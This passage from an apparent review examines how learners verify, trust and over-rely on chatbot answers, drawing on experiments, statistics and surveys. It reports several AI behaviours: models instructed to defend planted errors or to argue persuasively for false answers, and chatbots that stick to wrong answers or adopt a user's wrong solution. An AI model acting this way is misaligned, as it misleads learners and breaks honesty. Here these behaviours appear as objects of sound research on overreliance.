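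The researchers planted an incorrect ranking, 11 altered details in the summary and 20 false claims about Copenhagen in the trip task. For the summary and the trip, they measured overreliance as the share of planted errors left in each participant's final work. For the ranking, they compared each participant's performance with and without the model.

People who kept more errors in their travel plans tended to copy whole paragraphs five or six times a minute and paste them without editing. Those who kept fewer errors copied less and often revised what they pasted. In the summary and travel tasks, people who read carefully at the start also tended to end up with fewer errors. One participant who relied little on the model asked it about conditions on the moon and then ranked the items without its help.

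Nine people with high overreliance on the ranking task showed another pattern. They paused for a long time, typed a question to the model and then accepted its answer. Liu and colleagues interpret the pause as hesitation. If they are right, these people did suspect something, but they checked with the same model that had made the error, and it had been instructed to defend that error. The evidence is correlational and this group is small. Each task also had a 15-minute limit, so time spent checking mattered more than it would for someone studying at their own pace.

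*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) from verification and reliance, and distinguishes attempted from successful verification. In these terms, the nine people were apparently sceptical and attempted a check, but it failed and they relied on the answer anyway.

Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of how people treat chatbots that give information on an organisation's behalf, such as an airline's or a university's. They classified all 18 as examining reliance, but only six as examining verification and two as examining scepticism. Few of the studies involved a real organisation's chatbot, so nobody knows whether a university's logo makes students check less. The review found that people tended to rely less on wrong answers when the chatbot cited sources, which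 Blanchard and colleagues attribute to the answers being easier to check.

Expertise doesn't guarantee that someone will check either. The review notes that courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers for filing documents with invented citations. A lawyer can look up a case in minutes and would almost certainly discover that an invented one doesn't exist, so under the rule they clearly should have checked.

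### Whether asking a model counts as a check

Asking the same model again is a poor check because the second reply comes from the same training as the first. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) excluded this method from its comparison on the grounds that a model has the same biases when it looks for hallucinations as when it produces them. Developers reduce some errors by sampling a model's answer many times, but sampling doesn't remove a misconception that recurs each time.

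Asking the model to explain its answer can make a learner more likely to accept a wrong one. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with a model more often, whether or not it was right. Objecting to the answer is not a reliable check either. One of Shoufan and Esmaeil's students reported that a model defended its wrong answer, and another reported that the model adopted the student's solution even when that solution was wrong.

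A different model is a better choice for checking an answer, but it often makes the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided, even when the models came from different companies. When some models marked the answers of others, they gave less accurate models too much credit because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own.

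Overlap between two models' errors matters. Suppose that each model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, that 50 of these questions are the same for both, and that the models give the same wrong answer to 30 of the 50.

| | Errors overlap as described | Errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 850 | 810 |
| Same wrong answer | 30 | About 3 |
| Different answers | 120 | About 187 |
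| Chance that a shared answer is wrong | 3.4% | 0.4% |

Agreement lowers the chance of error from 10% to 3.4%, but would lower it to 0.4% if the errors were independent. Disagreement is more useful because, in the example, it exposes 70 of the first model's 100 errors, far more than most beginners would catch by reading. The learner still needs a textbook or another source to find out which answer is right on the 120 questions where the models disagree.

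Asking more models doesn't remove the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, their vote would be right more than 99% of the time. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but a learner would have had no way to tell which one.

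Different models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. This is weaker evidence about a learner's questions, because predicting events is a different task from recalling facts.

People in Yazan and colleagues' experiment who consulted other AI sources were more accurate overall, but the benefit was statistically significant only when the chatbot had been right. Consulting a second source seems to have reassured people about correct answers more than it corrected false ones. A second model that searches the web can do better if it leads the learner to a reliable page and the learner reads it.

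### Whether checking cancels the time saved

People who use a chatbot to save time may learn something false if they don't check its answers, but if they check everything, they end up reading the textbook they had hoped to avoid. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a study of long-term users, concludes that a model saves time only if prompting, checking and repairing together take less time than the old way of working. Some participants had stopped relying on models even for tasks the models could do in principle.

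The dilemma is less serious where an answer is easier to check than to find. A beginner may need a long time to solve x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 0, but can substitute x = 2 and get 8 − 24 + 22 − 6 = 0 within seconds. This confirms that 2 is a solution, though it doesn't show that 1 and 3 are also solutions. A beginner can rarely check definitions or historical facts this way.

Another option is to check only a sample. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) advises researchers to check every reference that a general-purpose model produces from memory. For tools that extract information directly from papers, it treats a 25% sample as enough for most purposes. This is teaching advice, which the course did not test in an experiment.

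A learner can gauge how reliable a model is by checking a sample of its answers, but most of the errors will remain. Suppose 100 answers each have a 5% chance of being wrong and the learner checks 25 of them. The sample has a 72% chance of containing at least one error. A novice who recognizes 40% of the errors they check has only a 40% chance of finding at least one. If they find none, they may conclude that the other 75 answers are safe.

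It makes more sense to check the claims that later work depends on. Imagine a study session that produces 20 claims. Three are definitions that the rest of the course builds on, and an error in one of them would cost 300 minutes. An error in any of the other 17 would cost 15 minutes. With p, d and c as they were for the novice, the rule gives:

| What the novice checks | Average saving | Time spent checking |
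|---|---|---|
| The 3 definitions | 18 minutes | 15 minutes |
| The other 17 claims | About 5 minutes | 85 minutes |
| All 20 claims | About 23 minutes | 100 minutes |

Checking everything wastes more than an hour, while checking only the three definitions saves a little time. Selective checking is a good answer to the dilemma, but the learner must know which claims the course builds on. A textbook's contents page or a syllabus can help with that, even if the learner does not yet understand the topics it lists.

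### When errors become rare

The rule treats d as fixed, but people may get worse at finding errors as models make fewer of them. Research on visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of bags, gives a reason to expect this. People miss a larger share of the targets when few images contain one, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. They also decide more quickly that there is nothing to find, according to *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation* (Godwin, Menneer and colleagues, 2015).

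People can miss far more targets when targets are rare. In a simulated baggage check described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of targets missed rose fourfold when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer. Trained radiologists and security officers also miss more targets when they are rare.

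The effect is also hard to remove. The same paper describes seven ways Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce it, such as having two people search together or forcing slower responses. Only mixing in bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback helped, and this also raised the number of false alarms. Rewards may help somewhat, since *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that they diminish the effect.

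If the effect carries over to reading, a more accurate model could leave a learner with nearly as many undetected errors as before. For example, if a model's error rate falls from 5% to 1% and a careful reader's detection rate falls from 90% to 60%, the average number of errors the reader misses in 100 answers falls only from 0.5 to 0.4. That is a 20% drop, even though the model makes 80% fewer errors.

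Nobody appears to have tested the prevalence effect on language model errors. Steinbach and colleagues' experiment cannot show what happens when errors are rare, because one group had no errors and every other group had them in at least half of its messages. The Georgia Tech classes do not settle the question either, because o1 made fewer errors than GPT-4 but its errors were probably also subtler.

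The effect might differ in reading, because people in a visual search know what they are looking for, whereas a learner usually isn't looking for errors and could not say what one would look like. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* adds that the effect sometimes arises because people get used to pressing the "absent" button, a habit with no obvious counterpart in reading. A direct test would plant the same false statements among many correct answers for one group of learners and among few for another, then compare how many each group caught.

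## Whether people match their reliance to a model's accuracy

A learner cannot check every answer, but could still rely more on a model that is usually right than on one that is often wrong. Calibrated reliance means adopting answers when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Overreliance is adopting too many wrong answers, and underreliance is rejecting too many right ones. Trust is how strongly a person expects the model to be right, and it differs from reliance because people do not always act on their expectations.

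People can match their reliance to a model's accuracy by judging each answer individually, which many learners do badly, or by learning from experience how accurate the model generally is.

### Two measures of calibrated reliance

Researchers usually ask people to answer a question alone, show them a model's advice and let them answer again. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out two measures that Schemmer and colleagues defined in 2023:

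- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the first answer is wrong and the advice is right, the share in which the person adopts the advice.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the first answer is right and the advice is wrong, the share in which the person keeps the first answer.

Imagine that Ana and Ben each disagree with a model on 40 two-option questions. The model is right on 20 and wrong on 20. Ana and Ben each switch to the model's answer 20 times.

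| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice (20 chances) | 18 | 10 |
| Switches to wrong advice (20 chances) | 2 | 10 |
| All switches | 20 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Relative AI reliance | 90% | 50% |
| Relative self-reliance | 90% | 50% |
| Right final answers | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

Ana and Ben rely on the model equally often, but Ana relies on it more when it is right, while Ben's choices about when to rely on it are no better than chance.

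Researchers need both measures because one can rise while the other falls. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on the features of a case, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. The examples seem to have made people more willing to switch to the AI's advice, whether or not it was right.

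Someone can score high on both measures and still do no better than a person who always adopts the model's answer. If a model is right in 90 of 100 disagreements, Ana ends up with 81 + 9 = 90 right answers, the same as someone who always adopts its answer. If the model is right in 95, she still gets 90, while the other person gets 95. A beginner who disagrees with an accurate model is often in this position. Following the model every time may then be the best policy, even though it means accepting every error.

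The measures also leave out cases where a person's first answer already matches the model's advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) explains that such cases do not clearly signal reliance. But they include those where the model repeats a learner's own mistake. A learner who asks what a term means may also have no first answer to compare. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, finds only limited research on whether such measures are valid across different subjects.

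### Advisers with good and bad records

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people adjust their reliance on an adviser to match the adviser's past accuracy. They ran four preregistered experiments, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plans before analysing the data.

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. Participants in the first two experiments got about 49% right, no better than guessing. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser in a chat window, for up to five minutes each, and answered again after each conversation.

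The adviser in the first three experiments was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for, true or false, and to be as persuasive as possible. To establish a track record, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation (ground-truth feedback).

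The table shows how many participants adopted the adviser's answer to the last question. A dash marks a record the experiment did not include.

| Experiment and adviser | Participant's first answer to the last question | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, model | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, model | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
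| 3, model | Confident and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, model | Confident and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, bare hint | Confident and right | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, bare hint | Confident and right | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4, model | Confident, right half the time | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human | Confident, right half the time | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In Experiment 1, 123 psychology students received feedback. The model's record affected how much they relied on it, but even when it had been wrong four times out of four, students switched to its answer in 61% of the final disagreements. These disagreements involved the questions on which students had been least confident, with an average confidence of 21%. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance because they were so unsure. The 61% is therefore less extreme than it looks, though still significantly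 above chance.

It is also far from what the record justified. On a two-option question, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the other option must be correct. Students who went by the record would never have followed the unhelpful model. The students did notice that the model was poor, rating its reliability at 2.5 out of 7 on average.

In Experiment 2, 128 students had the same conversations without feedback. About nine in ten in every group adopted the model's last answer, regardless of how accurate it had been before. The students again had some idea of its record, judging that the always-right model had made fewer errors than the others, but they did not rely on it more.

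The first two experiments took place at different times, so in Experiment 3 the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. They also made persuasion harder by ending with the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). With feedback, 67% of students followed the helpful model and 21% followed the unhelpful one. Without feedback, 38% followed the helpful model and 48% followed the unhelpful one, a difference that could easily be chance.

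In every group, the model argued for the wrong answer to this last question. Feedback cut the share of students misled by the unhelpful model from 48% to 21%, but raised the share misled by the helpful model from 38% to 67%. The second comparison was not one of the preregistered tests, but it matters most for someone using a good chatbot. A learner who sees that a model is usually right has reason to rely on it more, and is then less likely to question its occasional errors.

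### Bare hints and human advisers

In Experiment 3, some students received a hint instead of a conversation. The hint named an answer as correct but gave no reason. Hints persuaded 17% of students on the last question, compared with 42% for conversations. The source's record still mattered when students got feedback: 25% followed a helpful source of hints, and 6% followed an unhelpful one. Jones and colleagues take this as a sign that people may simply learn how reliable an adviser's answers are, while conversation makes any answer more persuasive.

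Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The 263 decision-makers were US adults recruited online, and all received feedback. Across the five conversations, they ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with a human adviser 65% of the time. A good record increased reliance on the model in the last conversation from 55% to 90%, but had no clear effect on reliance on human advisers.

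The human advisers' explanations may have undone the benefit of their record. The researchers told them which answer to defend, but they did not always know why a correct answer was right. Even when defending a correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of their conversations, compared with about 5% for the model. One human adviser defended a true claim by saying that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall.

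People relied heavily on the model from the start, siding with it in 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, before it had any track record. After it had given four right answers, they sided with it in 90%, which was not a significant rise. Jones and colleagues conclude that people begin with high trust in a model and lose it when they see errors, rather than building it up from a low level. A separate analysis with a better-matched starting point did find a rise, from 74% to 90%, so a good track record may also increase reliance.

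### Whether true answers are more persuasive

People could match their reliance to an adviser's accuracy without feedback if false answers were harder to defend than true ones. An adviser that kept arguing for false answers would lose more arguments and gradually look unreliable.

The last conversations in Experiments 1 and 4 give enough data to calculate the two measures of reliance. The adviser always disagreed with the participant's first answer, so participants who were given a true answer had started out wrong, and those given a false answer had started out right.

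| | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, model | 76% | 18% |
| Experiment 4, model | 78% | 37% |
| Experiment 4, human advisers | 65% | 67% |

People whose first answer was right usually gave it up when a model disagreed. In Experiment 1, they did so slightly more often than people whose first answer was wrong, though the difference was not significant. When the adviser was human, two thirds of the people who started out right kept their answer.

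When Jones and colleagues combined conversations from all four experiments, they found that true answers had a small advantage. Models won 81% of disagreements when they were right and 71% when they were wrong. The advantage was about 1 percentage point when participants were 50% confident in their first answer and about 17 points when they were 90% confident. Confidence made people who were right harder to persuade, but it had less effect on people who were wrong.

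This is little help to beginners, who are seldom confident about new material. Confidence was also an unreliable guide, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Nor did resisting a false answer teach people to rely less on the model that gave it. In the early conversations of Experiment 2, students yielded to the unhelpful model in far fewer disagreements than to the helpful one (53% against 83%), but at the end they followed both equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer but not to decide that the adviser is unreliable.

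### Arguing for a false answer and making an honest error

The main limit of these experiments is that the model was instructed to persuade. When it defended a false answer, it made false statements in 94% of conversations. A chatbot that hallucinates has no such instruction. It usually states the error to a person who has not yet given an answer, and it may back down when the person objects. In the experiments, the model won 71% of disagreements when it held its position and 8% when it gave way, but it gave way in only 4% of all conversations. An ordinary chatbot would probably give way more often, so figures such as 61% and 89% are likely to overstate how often a hallucination would replace a person's own answer.

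This objection applies less to the finding about feedback, because a bare hint contains no argument and hints produced the same pattern. The record had a clear effect when students received feedback and almost none when they did not. Few students followed hints, though, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

The design also removed a clue that people may have in ordinary life, which is how often an adviser agrees with them. Each participant had been right on exactly two of the first four questions, and the adviser agreed with exactly two of their answers, so participants could not use agreement to judge its quality. Outside the laboratory, an accurate model agrees more often with someone who knows the subject. Jones and colleagues cite an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in which people estimated the dates of historical events and could tell good advisers from bad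 ones without feedback. But only someone who knows roughly when the US Constitution was written can tell that an adviser who dates it to 1450 is unreliable.

Participants in these experiments earned nothing for right answers, and they had only five short conversations, far fewer than a regular user has. Still, people in a different task also failed to adjust without feedback. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an AI system recommended "Over 21" or "Under 21", and participants as a group showed no learning during the experiment.

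### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested people who could choose whether to ask a model. They define cognitive surrender as adopting a model's answer with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over one step, such as long division, but stays in charge of the reasoning.

Their three experiments used seven problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants had a chat window with GPT-4o beside each problem. Hidden instructions made the model give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

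In the first experiment, 238 people had access to the chat and 121 did not. Those with access used it on just over half of the problems and followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

| | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No access to the model | 45.8% |
| Access, model right | 71.0% |
| Access, model wrong | 31.5% |

People with access to the model were also more confident in their answers (77%, against 65% for people without it), although the model was wrong about half the time. Their confidence did not fall significantly as they saw more wrong answers from it.

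Many of the 80% who followed the model's wrong answer would have given it anyway, because the wrong answers were the tempting ones. Access to a model that gave wrong answers lowered the success rate by 14.3 points, and people used the chat on 53% of these problems. If those who asked would otherwise have done as well as the group without access, about 27 in every 100 of them lost a right answer (14.3 / 0.53 ≈ 27), and about 54 would have been wrong without help. Shaw and Nave count everyone who followed a wrong answer as having surrendered, but they cannot tell from their data which people did not think and which thought and made the same mistake.

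A second experiment gave some of its 485 participants a 30-second time limit. The limit lowered scores overall, but participants followed wrong answers at about the same rate with it (72%) as without it (75%).

The third experiment, with 450 people, is the most relevant to calibration. About half of them learned whether each answer was right as soon as they submitted it. They also earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer. The others got neither feedback nor a bonus.

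| When people used the chat | No feedback or bonus | Feedback and bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a right answer | 88% | 92% |
| Followed a wrong answer | 80% | 58% |

The gap between the two rates grew from about 8 points to 34, so reliance became much better calibrated, though people still followed most of the wrong answers. The experiment cannot separate the effect of feedback from that of money. The model was right or wrong at random, so no one could use its past record to predict whether its next answer was right. The improvement must therefore have come mainly from working harder on the problems themselves. Consistent with this, the success rate on a problem without the chat was also higher, at 64% against 42%.

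Extra effort works on these problems because they need only arithmetic and care, but it would help less when a beginner has to judge a definition in an unfamiliar subject. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses the idea of surrender to explain why students' use of generative AI was associated with weaker retention of mathematics, when earlier tools such as calculators had not had this effect. This explanation is an interpretation of the pattern in the data, as the study did not directly observe students giving up control.

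### What people think a model knows

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, which gives some information about its reliability, but users rarely see these probabilities. Researchers treat the probability of the chosen answer as the model's confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this figure with the confidence of people who read the model's answer and explanation. The final version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025 (UC Irvine, 2025).

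Each of the 301 participants read 40 answers and estimated the chance that each was right. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in the answers and the model's own confidence. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people and the model separate right answers from wrong ones, measured by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

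| Model | Questions | Discrimination by the model's confidence | Discrimination by people's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | Trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling the models' right answers from wrong ones, and on the multiple-choice questions they also overestimated the models' accuracy. The overestimate is partly a result of how Steyvers and colleagues chose the questions. They spread the questions across the whole range of the models' confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. A person who reasonably expected a chatbot to do better than that would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions does not explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

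A second experiment varied the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, and a third version gave only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was. People were more confident that an answer was right when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's confidence.

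Participants, most of whom had no special knowledge of the subjects, also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves after reading the model's answers. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions, so they would have done slightly better by always following the model.

These models are old, but newer work on explanations has found something similar. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice from a system that combined several kinds of data. People overrode 40.0% of its wrong advice when it came without an explanation and 37.7% when it came with one, a difference that was not significant. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 points overall, but they did not help people tell right advice from wrong. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) points out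 that readers find it hard to distinguish understanding an explanation from merely having read a fluent one. An explanation could therefore make a student more confident in the answer and in their own grasp of the topic, without giving them a better basis for either.

### Whether knowing the subject helps

People who know more should be better calibrated if people calibrate by comparing answers with what they know, but recent evidence only partly supports this. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research in which novices tended to rely on advice too much and experts too little. For example, experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. Knowledge may therefore raise relative self-reliance and lower relative AI reliance, making people more independent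 without necessarily making them better calibrated.

Jones and colleagues asked participants to rate their own expertise in physics, logic and probability. People with higher ratings got more of the first answers right, but they were no harder to persuade. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so this is weak evidence about experts. People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. Shaw and Nave likewise found that such people, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test, did better when the model was wrong.

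Knowledge of chatbots may help independently of knowledge of the subject. Yazan and colleagues found that people with higher chatbot literacy were better at identifying the accurate answer when the chatbot was misleading. People's reliance also depended on how difficult they thought the question was for the chatbot. This can help them match their reliance to its accuracy only if they judge the difficulty correctly, which a beginner may be unable to do.

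Struggling students seem to be at the greatest risk. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026), a review, describes research by Prather and colleagues (2024) in which stronger or better-calibrated beginners in programming could ignore a tool's poor suggestions, while struggling ones could be misled further. In a course on mathematical proof, *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) found that students with earlier difficulties and less confidence in their ability used a chatbot more and did worse in exams. The paper notes that the chatbot may not have caused the lower marks, since struggling students may both ask for more help and score worse.

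Here too, participants' knowledge was not randomly assigned. A study could randomly assign some participants to a lesson, then run Jones and colleagues' procedure without feedback. This would show whether knowledge can replace feedback.

### The argument from missing feedback

Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask models about things they do not already know, and that prompt feedback on the answers may be rare. For learners, the argument runs as follows:

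1. To match their reliance to a model's accuracy, people need to know how often it is right.
2. People who cannot judge the answers themselves have to find this out from outcomes, such as a mark or a correct solution.
3. Learners rarely see outcomes promptly.
4. Therefore learners' reliance does not track the model's accuracy.

The second premise is too strong, because people can also read about a model's accuracy. Jones and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which participants relied more on systems that the researchers had described as more accurate. Published test results can therefore help a learner choose a model, though a model's average accuracy may differ from its accuracy on the learner's own questions.

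Whether the third premise holds depends on what the learner is studying. Exercises with an answer key, code that can be run and graded tests all give learners outcomes, so they limit where the argument applies.

An answer key comes closest to the feedback in Experiment 1, because it gives the correct answer to each question immediately. But Jones and colleagues compared an adviser that was always right with one that was always wrong, and four outcomes were enough to tell them apart. Real models differ much less in accuracy. Suppose that one model gets 7% of exercises wrong and another 24%, and that errors are independent. The table gives the chance that a learner using each model sees no errors.

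| Exercises compared with the key | Model wrong 7% of the time | Model wrong 24% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 33% |
| 10 | 48% | 6% |
| 20 | 23% | 0.4% |

After four exercises, one in three users of the worse model would still have seen only correct answers, but after twenty, almost none would. A learner who checks the model's answers to a chapter of exercises against the key can therefore get a fair idea of its accuracy on that kind of exercise, and the argument fails in this case.

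The idea may not apply to less standard questions, such as one about a recent paper. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites research suggesting that people struggle to use a model's successes and failures in one area to predict its performance in another. An answer key also usually gives the result but not the explanation. The student who learned a false meaning for the standard deviation would have found that every calculation matched the key and concluded that the chatbot was reliable.

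Learners get outcomes even faster in programming, through error messages, but they also need tests, which compare a program's output with known results, to catch code that runs and computes the wrong thing. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* includes tests and traces (records of what a program did at each step) among the independent ways to determine whether a model's output is right. Yet Prather and colleagues found that struggling students still went wrong in programming, despite its unusually quick outcomes. An error message shows that the program is faulty, but a beginner may not know whether the fault lies in the model's suggestion or in their own changes to it.

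Graded tests come later and are harder to interpret. A student who loses marks in the fourth week may have misread the question, forgotten the method or learned something false from a chatbot in the second week. Jones and colleagues make the same point about job applications and business decisions, where so many things affect the outcome that people cannot easily trace a bad result to the advice. A teacher's written comment is more useful than a mark because it can identify the false belief, but by then the student may not remember where the belief came from.

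The argument is strongest for definitions, explanations and isolated facts, which seldom lead to an outcome that shows whether they were right. A student who asks who first proved a theorem will probably never learn whether the answer was right unless they look it up. When they judge answers by experience, some will therefore be of a kind they have never seen turn out right or wrong.

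## How finding an error changes trust

Learners sometimes find out from an answer key, a teacher or their own checking that an answer was wrong. This can lower their trust in the model without making them rely less on its next answer.

### Distrusting a model and copying its answer

A student with an exercise due in twenty minutes may tell a friend that the chatbot makes things up, then copy its answer and hand it in. The student relies completely on an answer they don't much trust. This can be sensible if they think the chatbot has a 60% chance of being right and they have only a 30% chance, because copying then makes them more likely to get the mark.

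*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 people. Participants read a one-sided article by ChatGPT in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. Some first read a short passage explaining why AI text can be biased or false. The passage lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning about the economy.

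Trust and reliance can also fall together. In *Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation*, 400 people read either a neutral text or a misleading AI article about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Similar explanations lowered general trust and reduced, but did not eliminate, the article's effect on beliefs. Asking learners only whether they trust a model is therefore a poor way to predict what they do with its answers.

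### Algorithm aversion

Older research on statistical forecasts suggests that people react strongly to a machine's mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people forecast either how well business students had done or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts next to the true results, a human forecaster's record (usually their own), both, or neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or the human's would determine their bonus.

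The humans' error was 15% to 29% higher than the model's in forecasts about students, and 90% to 97% higher in the airline rankings. Of the 741 people who saw both records, 83% saw the model do better. Even so, they chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen neither record and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing the human's larger errors did not consistently lower confidence in the human. Dietvorst and colleagues call this reluctance to use a better algorithm "algorithm aversion".

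Part of this finding seems to hold for language models. In the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, a record of being wrong half the time clearly reduced people's reliance on a model but not on human advisers, so errors seem to reduce trust in a model more than trust in a person. But people still followed the model with this record more than half of the time.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, also found that errors reduced people's reliance on an AI tool without ending it. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, knowing they would earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

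| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Expected reward if the tool kept the same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The bids fell by 6 cents while the expected reward fell by 20 cents. The last column is a rough guide, because participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted that they could write good ones. Still, they seem to have been cautious from the start and to have reacted only mildly to extra errors.

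Dietvorst's participants also had to commit to either the model or the human for all the forecasts that counted, whereas a learner using a chatbot can accept one answer and reject the next. This freedom may matter, since *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. Unlike many learners, the participants also saw the true result each time and could use their own judgement instead.

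### What Claude users said about unreliability

People who keep using a model can still worry about its errors. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (March 2026), a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries during one week of December 2025. Unreliability was the most common concern, raised by 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3%. Anthropic's definition of unreliability covers hallucinations, inaccuracy, fake citations and having to check so much that it defeats the purpose of using AI. One American said that an assistant that sounds sure but is often wrong creates a permanent "fact-check tax". Anthropic filed this remark under misinformation, so its categories overlap.

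A separate analysis counted benefits and harms mentioned anywhere in an interview. Unreliability was described as a harm to good decisions by 37% of people, and 79% of them, or about 29% of everyone interviewed, spoke from experience. Only 22% described AI as a help with decisions. This was the only one of five such comparisons in which more people mentioned the harm than the benefit. Nearly half of the lawyers had experienced unreliability first-hand, but lawyers also reported the highest rates of actual benefit to their decisions, so finding errors had evidently not driven them away.

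The interviews cannot show how many people stop using AI after finding an error, because Anthropic invited only people with Claude accounts, and those who had given up on AI were unlikely to answer. The interviewer also asked about hopes before concerns, which may have encouraged positive answers. Claude classified the replies, so its mistakes could affect the percentages. The figures are good evidence that many active users have encountered errors, but weaker evidence about the public or beginners.

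### Distrust that depends on the question

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe asked more directly how hallucinations had affected trust. They surveyed 192 people online, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 187 who used language models, 49% said their trust had not changed, 20% reported a small drop and 31% a significant one.

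Many users said their trust depended on the task. One would trust an answer completely if a mistake did not matter, but only "70-80%" if the answer had to be right. Another relied on ChatGPT for everyday questions and purchases but would never trust it on important, complex questions, especially in areas they knew nothing about. Ryser and colleagues conclude that users adjusted their trust rather than losing it in general. That conclusion fits these comments better than it fits the 31% who reported a significant loss of trust.

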